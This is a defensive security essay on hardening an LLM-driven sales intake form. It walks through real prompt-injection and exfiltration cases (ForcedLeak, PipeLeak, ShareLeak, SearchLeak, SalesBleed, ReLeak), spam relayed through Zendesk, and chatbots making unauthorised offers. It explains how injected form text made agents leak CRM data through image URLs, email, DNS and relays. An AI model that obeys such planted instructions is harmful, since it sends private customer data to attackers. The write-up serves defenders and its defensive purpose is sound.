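The server should also cap input length. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on PAI-Judge, a commercial scoring service from Alibaba. Ordinary attacks failed, but optimised text followed by a long irrelevant passage raised average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6. A 2,000-character limit enforced by the server leaves less room for such a passage. The survey also reports that changing the prompt template alone can shift a model's resistance by up to 40 percentage points, so published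 results for a model are limited evidence of how well it will resist attacks with the company's own prompt.

### Borderline reviews, rate limits and audits

Model-written scores are unstable near a threshold even without an attack. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the same five marks from highest to lowest instead of lowest to highest. GPT-4o then gave a different mark to 20% to 24% of the answers, depending on the test set. Since reordering a list can change that many marks, the difference between a 69 and a 71 means very little.

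A person should therefore review enquiries that score close to the cut-off. Under the points table, these will often come from honest firms that are too new to be in any directory and so can't score more than 65. The reviewer can usually decide whether to phone after two minutes with the original message. They need the message itself because a summary may make the visitor's claim look like the company's own finding.

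Reviewing borderline leads catches small manipulations of the score. But if the company still lets the model choose the score, an injected instruction that succeeds will produce a 95, well above the range that anyone reviews.

Rate limits can reduce the harm from a flood of false enquiries. A cap on submissions per email address or network address stops a crude script but not an attacker with hundreds of addresses. A cap on alerts to the sales team is harder to evade. For example, the program could send at most 15 alerts a day and hold the rest until someone has looked at the queue. That limits the loss to five hours a day, however many enquiries the attacker sends. But false enquiries can then fill the queue and delay real ones, so enquiries from verified firms should go first.

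A random audit finds manipulated enquiries that the other checks miss, with a success rate that depends on how common they are. If a share p of enquiries is manipulated, a random sample of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. During the flood, 250 of 450 high-scoring enquiries are false, so a random sample of five would include at least one 98% of the time. At a background rate of 1%, a sample of 50 would include at least one only 39% of the time, and reaching 95% would take a sample of about 300.

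Reading the sample isn't enough, because a convincing false enquiry looks like an honest one. Salespeople should also record after each call whether the need and the date were real. If half of the enquiries that gave a date within a month turn out to have no real date, the company can reduce the points it gives for dates without identifying who lied.

### When an honest visitor gets flagged

Every filter of this kind flags some honest people. The 86.1% estimate implies that about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés came from applicants who had not deliberately hidden anything. Typical causes were decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers and footers. The image-based detector made a different mistake, sometimes reporting visible text as hidden. An employer that automatically rejected flagged applicants would have turned these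 people away because of their résumés' formatting.

Attacks are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a detector for the sales form catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of honest enquiries. With 10 attacks among 1,000 submissions, it flags 9 attacks and about 20 honest enquiries. Some of those 20 will come from good customers, such as a security firm that mentions prompt injection because it wants help with it.

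An attacker can also use flagging to get another firm blocked. Anyone can submit the form with the office manager's address and an obvious injection, and if the company blocks flagged firms, it will block her next enquiry. A flag should therefore apply only to the submission, never to the firm named in it.

The response to flagged text can be mild, because the score rarely has to depend on that text. The program can remove anything a human reader couldn't have seen and score what is left. Visitors lose nothing if the claims in their hidden text are true and also appear in the visible text. For the remaining cases, the rule-based résumé detector reports the exact excerpt that triggered it, so a reviewer can tell a stray watermark from a hidden list of skills in a few seconds.

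## Getting attacker text into outbound replies

The lead score stays inside the company, but the reply goes out by email under the company's name. An attacker can type someone else's address into the sales form. That person then gets an email from a company they never contacted, with text the attacker chose, such as a false warning and a scammer's phone number.

Attacker text in outbound replies also harms the company that sends them. Recipients blame the company because its name is on the message, mail providers may start treating its real emails as spam, and a reply that promises a discount may cost it money.

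An attacker can also reach an employee without any email leaving the company. The salesperson reads a summary in the CRM, and the attacker can try to get that summary to include a link labelled as the customer's requirements document. Checking that the visitor owns the email address would protect the stranger but not the salesperson, so the defences for each have to be chosen separately.

### Confirmation emails that repeat what the visitor typed

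Attackers sent their own text through other people's forms long before anyone connected a form to a language model. Naked Security's *How web forms can steal your bandwidth and harm your brand* describes a version that the Russian security company Dr.Web found in newsletter sign-ups. A careful company first emails the address to confirm that its owner wants to subscribe, and some of these emails greet the owner by name. The attacker enters the victim's address and puts an advertisement with a link in the name field. The victim then gets an email in the company's own design that starts with "Hi" and continues with the advertisement.

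Mail providers have three common checks for forged senders, and this email passes all of them:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the sending server is on a list that the domain's owner publishes.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature, which identifies the domain that signed the message and reveals any later change to the signed parts.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets its owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

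The company's own server sent and signed the email, so it is genuine. None of the three checks covers who chose the words.

The attack is still in use. *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a real Dell order confirmation for $736.09 of software that the recipient never bought. The attacker had entered "Helpline" and a phone number as the shipping address, and Dell's system included them in the email. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research team, this campaign and a similar one through the retailer Staples produced about 1,400 messages. Diana Brown of Talos describes attackers using notifications from GitHub and Atlassian in a similar way to steal login details.

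Recipients can't do much about these emails. In TechRadar's *"Normal" websites are being hijacked to overload victims with spam*, Talos said of an earlier campaign that most emails from such forms are legitimate and the malicious ones blend in. The sender therefore has to fix the problem, and Talos advises platforms to reject or flag phone numbers, web addresses and line breaks in fields where they don't belong. That works for a name field but not for the sales form's message field, where an honest buyer may well leave a phone number.

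Naked Security's simpler rule is to reuse nothing from the form except the email address. The recipient may not be the person who filled in the form, so there is no good reason to greet them by name. Some readers suggested adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated submissions. Naked Security replied that this only slows the abuse, because the email can still carry an attacker's text.

### The Zendesk relay-spam waves

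Zendesk sells software for handling support requests, which it calls tickets. Many of its customers let anyone open a ticket without logging in, and their accounts automatically emailed an acknowledgement to whatever address the person gave. The acknowledgement could include the ticket's title.

In October 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of these acknowledgements in a few hours from hundreds of companies, including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post. Some subject lines warned of a supposed police investigation and others were insults. Zendesk limited how many requests someone could create at once, but the attacker spread the requests over many companies. If 500 companies each send ten emails, the victim gets 5,000, but no single company sees anything unusual.

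Zendesk calls this relay spam, and its advisory describes it as "not a Zendesk vulnerability, but a potential side effect" of accounts that accept requests from unverified users. Nobody had broken into an account or exposed personal data through Zendesk. The advisory recommends that companies accept tickets only from users they have added, and that they remove certain placeholders (template slots that the software fills from the ticket) from the first reply. Zendesk's *How to effectively prevent and block spam tickets received from anonymous users* lists four placeholders that spammers target: the title, and the requester's first name, last name and full name. It also warns that removing the form from the website doesn't help, since attackers can send requests straight to the server.

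Zendesk suppresses the message text in first replies from open accounts. But it doesn't suppress the title or the names, and the attackers needed only the title. The protection also doesn't extend to placeholders inside reusable blocks of text, or to emails that timed automations send. A template without placeholders avoids the need for a rule that covers every dangerous field and every route.

A much larger wave began on 18 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk tickets hijacked in massive spam campaign*. The spammers used the support systems of Discord, Tinder, Riot Games, Dropbox, two Tennessee state departments and many others. Malwarebytes' *Spammers abuse Zendesk to flood inboxes with legitimate-looking emails, but why?* (2026) reports that some people received over 1,000 emails. The subject lines offered free Discord subscriptions or announced fake takedown orders, but nobody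 had reported malicious links or scam phone numbers, and Malwarebytes did not know what the attackers wanted. A flood of emails can be useful to attackers even without links. Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* describes attacks, reported in November 2026, in which criminals flood an employee's inbox and then contact them on Microsoft Teams, posing as IT support. It is not known whether the Zendesk spammers planned anything similar.

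Zendesk added monitoring and stricter limits. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily digest from Austria's computer emergency team, recorded that people were again getting hundreds of messages in early February, some asking them to activate an account. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* concluded that the new features didn't seem to be working. emailexpert (2026), an email industry site, reported that some companies whose systems sent the spam found their genuine support emails more likely to land in spam folders, and warned that the damage could last weeks or months.

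On 26 February, Zendesk (2026) announced a stronger fix, which it rolled out between March and May. When someone who isn't logged in submits a request, Zendesk suspends the ticket and sends a short standard email with a one-time link. The ticket becomes active, and the usual acknowledgement goes out, only after somebody clicks the link or support staff reactivate the ticket. This also covers requests sent straight to the server, but not tickets created by email, chat or phone. An attacker can still email a support address with the victim's address forged as the sender, so that the acknowledgement goes to the victim. In September 2026, Zendesk was due to start turning on SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks for incoming mail in accounts that had them switched off.

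Many customers were angry about the verification email. In *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, Tommy12 (2026) asked for a way to turn it off, and the thread drew 79 replies. Several people expected to lose enquiries from customers who wouldn't bother with another step. One reply came from an email provider whose customers often write in because they can't get into their email, so they couldn't click the link. Zendesk added an off switch but warned that it might turn verification back on for accounts under attack.

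Zendesk's claim that this was no vulnerability is fair in a narrow sense, since the software did what its customers had configured it to do. But KrebsOnSecurity was right that the attack would have failed if those customers had checked addresses before replying, and Zendesk now checks them by default. The attack belongs in a threat model whether or not it counts as a vulnerability, because it let an attacker send text of their choice to a third party in a company's name.

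### What a language model adds

The Zendesk spammers controlled a title and a name, and the company had written the rest of the email. In the first version of the sales form, the model writes the whole reply. An attacker can enter a stranger's address and use the message field to tell the model what to write. The model can then write a persuasive letter in the company's tone and mention details from the website of the stranger's employer. Limiting the message's length doesn't limit the reply, because a one-line instruction can produce a full page.

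A filter that looks for copied text would catch an advertisement repeated word for word, but not one that the model has rephrased or translated at the attacker's request. Blocking web addresses in the message field also fails if the attacker describes an address in words and has the model write it out as a working link. The server can block such links by checking the finished reply and allowing only links to the company's own site, but it can't screen persuasive text with a similar list of allowed sentences.

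LLMs that write to strangers have already followed instructions planted in the recipients' profiles. In 2025 Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile telling any LLM to include a flan recipe in its message to him. Anna Good reported in the Daily Dot that he soon got a recruiter's email containing one. In a LinkedIn comment quoted by the Daily Dot, Mattis wrote that the exchange wasn't a parody, that the recruiter had admitted this, and that the recruiter had probably found his email address outside LinkedIn. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* covers a later case, in which a recruiter's message addressed a software developer as "My Lord" and continued in Old English, as his profile had instructed.

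These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the recruiters whose software ignored such instructions. They suggest that some companies send model-written messages without an employee reading them first, since an employee would presumably have noticed the flan. The joke was harmless because the person who planted the instruction also received the email, but an attacker using the sales form can choose a different recipient.

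### Promises the company never authorised

A model can also offer something that the company doesn't want to provide. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

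Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, even though the chatbot's reply had linked to the page with that answer. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

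Nobody had attacked that chatbot, and that matters legally. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on a careless and inaccurate statement. A visitor who tricks the sales form's model into offering 80% off would struggle to show reasonable reliance. But if the attacker has the offer sent to someone else, that person doesn't know the model was tricked. The decision doesn't settle whether the company would owe the recipient anything, because Moffatt was already a customer.

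Publicity can cost a company money even without a court ruling. Harris (2026), in *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, reports on a man who submitted an online enquiry to BMW Toronto and got a text from "Quinn", the dealership's AI assistant. Quinn offered $27,162.79 for his car, exactly what he still owed on it. When he asked for $28,000, Quinn said this "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot*. The dealership withdrew the offer, saying the chatbot had confused the loan balance with a purchase price. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reports that the dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it. Quinn's offer was a mistake, but an attacker could try to get the same result deliberately.

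A British shop owner's account describes something closer to an attack, though it rests on an anonymous Reddit post. According to dev.ua's summary, a customer chatted with the shop's bot for an hour, got it to demonstrate percentage calculations, and pretended to be impressed. The bot invented a 25% discount code, then raised the discount to 80%. The customer ordered more than £8,000 worth, and the owner later refunded the money. Reddit users disagreed about who would win in court. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal article that cites the post, argues that a business should stand behind whatever its chatbot tells customers.

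A disclaimer at the bottom of the reply that AI can make mistakes is probably weak protection. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a ruling of 9 June 2026 in which a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. That case was about false claims that harmed two publishers, so it doesn't decide whether a discount is binding. Still, it is much safer not to let the model generate prices. If a reply has to quote one, the server can insert it from the price list.

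### Five ways to write the reply

| Reply design | Attacker text that can reach the recipient | Benefit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed acknowledgement | None | The company knows every word in advance | It doesn't answer the question, and attackers can still send it in bulk |
| Template that the model picks from a closed list | None, but the attacker may influence the choice | Common questions get a useful answer | The model picks the wrong template |
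| Template with checked slots | Only values on the company's lists | The reply fits the enquiry | One loosely checked slot lets free text back in |
| Free draft that a person approves | Whatever the person misses | It can answer anything | It takes staff time, and people approve bad drafts |
| Free draft sent automatically | Anything | It is fast and flexible | The attacker writes in the company's name |

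If replies come from a closed list of templates, the company should assume that an attacker can send any of them to any visitor. A template thanking someone for their interest is fine, but an attacker could use one announcing that their account is closed as a prank. The choice of template can also leak information, up to three bits per reply with eight templates (log₂ 8), so the model that chooses shouldn't have any secrets in its context.

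Checked slots are a good compromise if the lists are short. A template with one of six products and one of twelve months has 72 possible versions, and an employee could read them all before launch. That would be impossible if the template also included the visitor's first name, because the server can't check names against a list.

Having a person approve 1,000 drafts a month takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. If templates cover 95% of enquiries, the remaining 50 drafts take less than two hours. The approver needs to see the original message and the destination address, because a harmless-looking draft may be addressed to someone who never asked for it. How reliably people catch bad drafts is disputed.

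The company's first version sent free-form drafts automatically because this gives honest visitors the best service. A second model could check each draft, but an attacker who can influence the draft may be able to steer the checker too.

### The sales form's new reply step

When a submission arrives, the server saves it as unconfirmed and sends this email, whatever the form contains:

```
Subject: Please confirm your request

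Someone used this email address to contact our sales team.
If it was you, open this link to confirm: [one-time link]
If it was not you, you can ignore this email.
```

The attacker now controls only where the email goes and when. The server should accept exactly one address and reject line breaks and commas, which some mail software treats as the start of another recipient. The link contains a random code and no values from the form.

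After the visitor confirms, the model reads the message and returns a product and a month. The server checks both against its lists, fills in the template and sends it to the confirmed address. The model no longer has an email tool, which also stops it from emailing CRM records to an attacker. The office manager receives: "Hello. Thank you for asking about room booking. You would like to start by March. Our sales team will contact you soon." This is plainer than the replies the model used to write, but it still shows her that the company understood her.

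An attacker can still use the fixed email to help flood a victim's inbox. The server can limit this by sending each address at most one confirmation email per day and capping the hourly total. If an attacker uses 1,000 companies' forms, the victim will still get 1,000 emails, but only one will come from this company, and it won't contain the attacker's text.

Some honest visitors won't click to confirm their address, as Zendesk's customers feared. If one in ten doesn't, that is 100 enquiries a month. The points table caps these enquiries at 50, so they never trigger an alert. A salesperson could review them once a week and phone the promising firms on a number from the business directory. That salesperson shouldn't be able to mark an address as confirmed. In Zendesk's system, an employee who reactivates a ticket by mistake sends the acknowledgement to an unverified address.

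### What confirmation proves

Confirmation proves that a person or program with access to the mailbox opened the link. Some security software opens links automatically to scan them, so the link should lead to a page with a confirmation button instead of confirming at once. Even then, a stranger who knows the company might press the button out of curiosity.

Confirming an email address doesn't prove that the mailbox's owner wrote the message, or that anything in the message is true. A confirmed address at the architects' own domain is useful evidence that someone can read mail there, but it doesn't show that they have the authority to buy software. A confirmed webmail address shows even less, since an attacker can open one in a few minutes.

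Confirmation also doesn't make free text safe. An attacker can confirm their own address, get the model to write a scam, receive it in an email with the company's valid DKIM signature, and resend that email to thousands of people. The signature doesn't cover the mailboxes each copy is delivered to, so it stays valid as long as nobody changes the signed parts. DMARC needs only SPF or DKIM to pass, so the copies pass that check too. The sales form therefore uses checked slots even after confirmation, which limits an attacker to 72 possible replies, none of them worth resending.

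### The summary that the salesperson reads

Confirming the visitor's address does not protect the salesperson, because an attacker with a real mailbox can confirm it and still put a malicious link in the message. Naked Security notes that attackers have long used contact forms to get their text into internal emails, which often skip the spam filtering applied to outside mail. A model-written summary also hides where the text came from.

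The alert to the salesperson needs no free text, only the score, the product, the month and a link to the CRM record, all of which the server can check or create itself. In the CRM, the summary should appear as plain text without clickable links, under a heading such as "Claims made by the visitor" and next to the original message. If the summary includes a phone number, the salesperson should ignore it and call the number listed in the directory.

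## Restricting where data and messages can be sent

The sales form's model no longer has an email tool, so it can't email customer records to a stranger. But data can still leave through an image in a chat window, or through any decision the visitor can see, such as whether they get a phone call. The salesperson's AI assistant also reads stored messages from the form, and it may have more ways to send data than the form's model ever had.

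### Three conditions for theft

To steal private data through a language model, an attacker needs three things at once:

- text the attacker wrote is in the model's context;
- private data is within the model's reach, either in the context or through a tool;
- an outbound channel carries something the model influences to a place the attacker can observe.

Removing any one of these stops the theft. If the model can read a stranger's message but no customer records, it has none to leak. If it can read both but its output goes only into a database the stranger can't see, the stranger learns nothing.

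The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025, and his *ForcedLeak* applies the name to the Salesforce attack. The idea appeared earlier in a conference talk on Microsoft's Copilot, in which Bargury (2024) listed a way in, control of the model's instructions, and a way out "to impact".

Meta published a similar rule, the Agents Rule of Two, later in 2025. It recommends that an agent meet at most two of three conditions: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can communicate externally or change state. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

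The main difference is that Meta's rule includes the phrase "change the state". It therefore covers the attack in Tenable's test, where the attacker set the price of a trip to $0 without needing any data to leave. Willison's lethal trifecta doesn't describe that attack because it is a warning about data theft. Meta's rule is a broader design limit, with an exception for supervised agents.

The redesigned sales form meets Meta's rule. Its model reads strangers' messages and its answers end up in the CRM, but it has no access to other customers' records.

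### Why the destination is often the easiest to check

The company can't remove the attacker's text, because the form has to accept text from strangers. It can limit the private data a model can read, and has done so for the form's own model. This works less well for the salesperson's assistant, which is useful because it can read the CRM.

A destination is a short piece of text with a strict format. Ordinary code can compare it with a list of approved destinations and refuse any that aren't listed, without interpreting the message or working out why the model is sending it. Injected text has no effect on that comparison, however persuasive it is. The list can also be short, since an assistant that needs to read 5,000 customer records may need to email only 12 salespeople.

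Security companies disagree about the limits of fixed checks. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) quotes executives on both sides, each recommending the approach their company sells. Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike considers observing what an agent does a solvable problem, but not judging what it intends. Naor Paz of Capsule Security calls intent "the new perimeter", and his company uses small language models to judge each tool request before it runs.

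A fixed list of allowed destinations suits a sales form, which sends data to only a handful of places. An agent that contacts new people all day may well need more than that. The difficulty with a list is finding every channel that can send data out and making sure the list allows only what the team intends. Attackers and researchers have found ways around several such lists since 2025.

### Records emailed straight to the attacker

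In the simplest case, nothing effectively restricted where an agent could send data. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a test in which the security company Zenity attacked its own replica of a customer-service agent. McKinsey had built the original with Copilot Studio, and Microsoft used it as a flagship example of the product.

The researchers emailed injected instructions to the replica, which replied with an email containing customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of reports by security researchers but describes this one as sobering. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft fixed the flaw, though the researchers expected people to find other ways to mislead such agents.

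An email agent is especially exposed because an attacker can use email both to send it input and to receive data in its reply.

### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

ForcedLeak used an image instead of an email. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and that server receives the full address. If the address ends with a list of customers, the server's owner can read the list in the server's log, even if the image doesn't exist.

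In Noma's attack, instructions submitted in a lead form take effect when an employee asks Agentforce about that lead. The theft then takes three steps:

1. Agentforce looks up the email addresses of other leads.
2. It adds an image to its answer and puts those email addresses in the image's address.
3. The employee's browser requests the image, which delivers the email addresses to the attacker's server.

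Salesforce had anticipated attacks through images. Its pages had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a browser may load images and other material. But the list included an old Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Willison describes how Noma's researchers registered the domain and received the lead data in their server logs.

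Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. According to Nudge Security, Salesforce regained control of the domain on 8 September and began to enforce an allowlist called Trusted URLs on the output of its AI agents. The security company PromptArmor says Salesforce replaces any address outside the list with a placeholder before the answer reaches the screen, so the browser never requests the image and the employee can't click a malicious link. A rule that only restricted image loading would still have let the employee click the link.

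Salesforce described the allowlist as a control that works "after a successful prompt injection". This is sensible because such a control doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacker's text. But the allowlist covered web addresses, not email, which Agentforce could also send.

### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed an attack on Agentforce that it named PipeLeak. The attacker puts instructions in a public lead form. When an employee later asks the agent to review the lead, the agent retrieves CRM records and emails them to the attacker (CSO Online, *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks*, 2026).

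Trusted URLs didn't stop the leak, because the data left in an email that the agent had permission to send. The employee saw no sign of it. One submission could extract many records, and Capsule found no upper limit. Paz told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM."

On the same day, Capsule disclosed a similar attack, named ShareLeak, on Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The attacker entered text imitating a system message in the comment field of a public form built with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing product. Copilot Studio placed this text next to the agent's real instructions. The agent then looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected SharePoint lists and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook.

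In that test, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious but didn't stop the data from leaving. Data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information being sent out, didn't react because the system treated the Outlook action as authorised. The company had approved sending email without limiting who could receive it. VentureBeat recommends letting such agents email only addresses at the organisation's own domains.

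Capsule found ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rates the attack as low in complexity and requiring no privileges. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces the advisory data, lists no known exploitation. The VentureBeat article describes only what happened in Capsule's tests, although its headline could give the impression that data kept leaking after the patch.

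### Whether Salesforce fixed PipeLeak

According to CSO Online, Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection in PipeLeak but called the email route "configuration-specific" because customers could already require a person to confirm the agent's emails. Capsule objected that the default settings were unsafe and that requiring approval for every action would leave an agent with little autonomy. On the day of disclosure, Capsule said Salesforce had closed the web-address route from ForcedLeak but not the email route.

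After VentureBeat published its article, a Salesforce spokesperson said, according to Claw Times, that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now turns on human confirmation by default for email actions.

Both accounts can be true, because Capsule described the product as it had tested it and Salesforce described a newer default. With default settings, Capsule's demonstration would probably now stop at the confirmation step. But the reported change adds an approver without restricting the recipients, so the records can still go to any address if a customer turns confirmation off or an employee approves the wrong email. A company that uses Agentforce should check its own settings instead of relying on the word "remediated".

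### SearchLeak and the relay through Bing

In SearchLeak, the data went to a domain that was on the allowlist, still registered and under Microsoft's own control. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a user's email, calendar and files. The attacker's text arrived in a link instead of a form:

1. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's real search page. The link contains a search query, which Copilot treats as instructions.
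2. Copilot searches the victim's mailbox and writes an answer containing an image, with the title of an email in the image's address.
3. The browser requests the image while Copilot is still writing the answer.
4. The request goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the page's content security policy allows.
5. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture to analyse. Its server fetches that address, which belongs to the attacker and contains the email's title.

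The victim's browser contacts only Bing. The policy applies to the browser, so it has no effect on what Bing's server does next. Email titles can be sensitive because many services put login codes in them.

Microsoft had a check that turned such images into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the answer. By then, the browser had already sent the request. Replacing untrusted addresses, as Salesforce does, avoids this problem if it happens before anything appears on the screen.

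The severity ratings for these attacks are hard to compare. Varonis reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) gives Microsoft's score as 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim has to click. Both may be right, since the label and the score can differ for a single flaw. For ShareLeak, STAR Labs lists a Microsoft label of "critical" and a numerical score of 7.5.

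### Further ways out after each fix

In 2026, Trusted URLs failed to block even the kind of channel it was meant to control. In the SalesBleed attack, which Zenity published that September, instructions in a lead form made Agentforce collect company names and deal sizes. Poireault reports that the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to find the server for a domain name. A lookup for a name under the attacker's domain reaches a server the attacker runs, so stolen data included in the name gets out even if no page or image loads. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

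*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato Networks disclosed on 3 December. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot finds it while working on an ordinary request, even if the victim never opens it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the environment where that code runs, but the block failed.

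Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image version again sent its data through Bing. Microsoft patched the three attacks between 17 September and 15 November, months after Varonis described the Bing relay in SearchLeak. Cato knows of no case where the three attacks were used in the real world.

These attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, and the vendors fixed most of the vulnerabilities within a few months. In ForcedLeak, PipeLeak, ShareLeak and SearchLeak, the attacker's text supplied an address, the model passed it on, and other software used it.

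### Every way out of the sales form

A team can look for the same weakness by listing each outbound channel and asking who chooses its destination. There are four possible answers:

- Configuration: the company's developers or administrators fixed it in advance.
- A verified record: the server takes it from a record that someone has checked.
- The form: the visitor typed it.
- The model: it appears in the model's output.

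| Outbound channel | What it can carry | Who chose the destination at first | Who chooses it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's email tool | Anything in the context | The model | Nobody (removed) |
| Images and links in the summary | Anything in the context | The model | Nobody (plain text only) |
| Reply to the visitor | At first free text, now a product and a month | The form | A verified record (the confirmed address) |
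| Confirmation email | Fixed text and a one-time link | Did not exist | The form |
| Request for the company website | The address that the visitor typed | The form | The form |
| Request to the business directory | The firm's domain | Did not exist | Configuration |
| Request to the company that runs the model | The whole context | Configuration | Configuration |
| Alert to a salesperson | Score, product, month and a CRM link | Configuration | Configuration |
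| Logs and error reports | Copies of the context | Configuration | Configuration |
| Phone call | The fact that the score reached 70 | The form (a number in the message) | A verified record (the directory) |

The rule is that neither the form nor the model may choose where private data goes.

Form input still determines two of the destinations in the last column, but both follow the rule because neither message contains private data. The confirmation email has the same text for everyone. The request for the company website contains only the address the visitor typed, and the server sends it before looking anything up in the CRM.

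A developer can easily make that second channel unsafe, for example by letting the model open more pages on the visitor's website to find the firm's size. The model then writes the page addresses, so an attacker who owns the website can instruct it to put other text from its context into them. A web search tool creates the same risk because the search terms also leave the company.

When the server requests a website that a visitor has entered, it should also refuse addresses on the company's internal network, including when an outside site redirects it to one. Otherwise, a visitor could enter the address of an internal page that the server may be able to reach even though the visitor can't, and the server would copy that page into the context.

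### What counts as a verified record

The sales form has almost no private data to send, but other intake systems have more. A support system, for example, may have to email a customer an invoice. The server should take the email address from the customer's account, even if the ticket says "I've changed my address, please use this one". The customer can change the address after logging in.

The destination address must come from the record of the person whose data is in the message. If the support system allowed messages to any customer's verified address, an attacker could open an account and receive other customers' data, such as their invoices, at an approved address.

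The model also must not be able to edit the record that holds the destination address. If it can change an account's email address and then send an invoice to "the address on file", an attacker can use those two steps to choose where the invoice goes. The same risk applies to configuration that anyone with the CRM's integration key can rewrite.

Configured destinations also need review. The model provider receives every message in full, so the sales company has to decide whether to trust it with the data. If an engineer's AI tool reads the logs, that tool needs its own channel list.

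The salesperson's assistant needs these restrictions most. It meets all three conditions for data theft if it reads lead messages, searches the CRM and displays images. Turning off images and links from outside the company would remove one channel with little disruption, and limiting its email tool to colleagues would restrict another.

### How allowlists fail

An allowlist is a statement about who controls each destination, and it can be wrong from the start or become wrong later.

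**Lapsed domains.** In ForcedLeak, the allowlist entry was correct when Salesforce added it and became dangerous when the domain's registration expired. Someone should be responsible for each entry and delete it when the company stops using the domain. Renewal reminders help, but less than keeping the list short. Willison notes that the ForcedLeak entry covered every subdomain, so whoever bought the domain could use any of them.

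**Redirects.** Many websites have a page that forwards visitors to another address, for example to count clicks on newsletter links. If an allowed site forwards to any address given to it, an attacker can write a link that starts at the allowed site and ends at their own. A program that checks only the first address will follow it. The program should either refuse redirects or check each new address before requesting it.

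In SearchLeak, Bing acted as a relay by fetching the attacker's address itself instead of forwarding the browser there. Translation services, image resizers and tools that turn web pages into documents may do the same. Varonis advises companies to check their allowlists for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. Microsoft owned the relay in SearchLeak, so companies can't assume that their own domains are safe to allow. Zenity describes EchoLeak, a Copilot attack from June 2025, as another case in which data left through a trusted Microsoft domain.

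If the company allows a popular file-sharing service's domain because it keeps its brochures there, it also allows any account an attacker opens on that service. Allowing a webmail provider's domain for email admits everyone with a free mailbox there. For shared hosts like these, the allowlist has to name the company's own account, folder or mailbox. If a service doesn't make accounts distinguishable by their addresses, the company can't safely allow it.

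**Link previews.** When someone posts a web address in a team chat, the chat program often fetches the page without a click to show its title and picture. If the sales form sent its summaries to a team chat, a summary containing a web address as plain text could leak data as soon as it arrived. The form's alert avoids this because the server creates its only link. Previews inside AI products need the same care. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw, since patched, in which a preview of web page code let chat data out despite ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

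Even a correct list of allowed destinations can fail if the program compares addresses with it carelessly. A program that accepts any address containing the company's domain will also accept an attacker's address with that domain somewhere in the middle. The program should separate the address into its parts and compare the whole domain name with the list.

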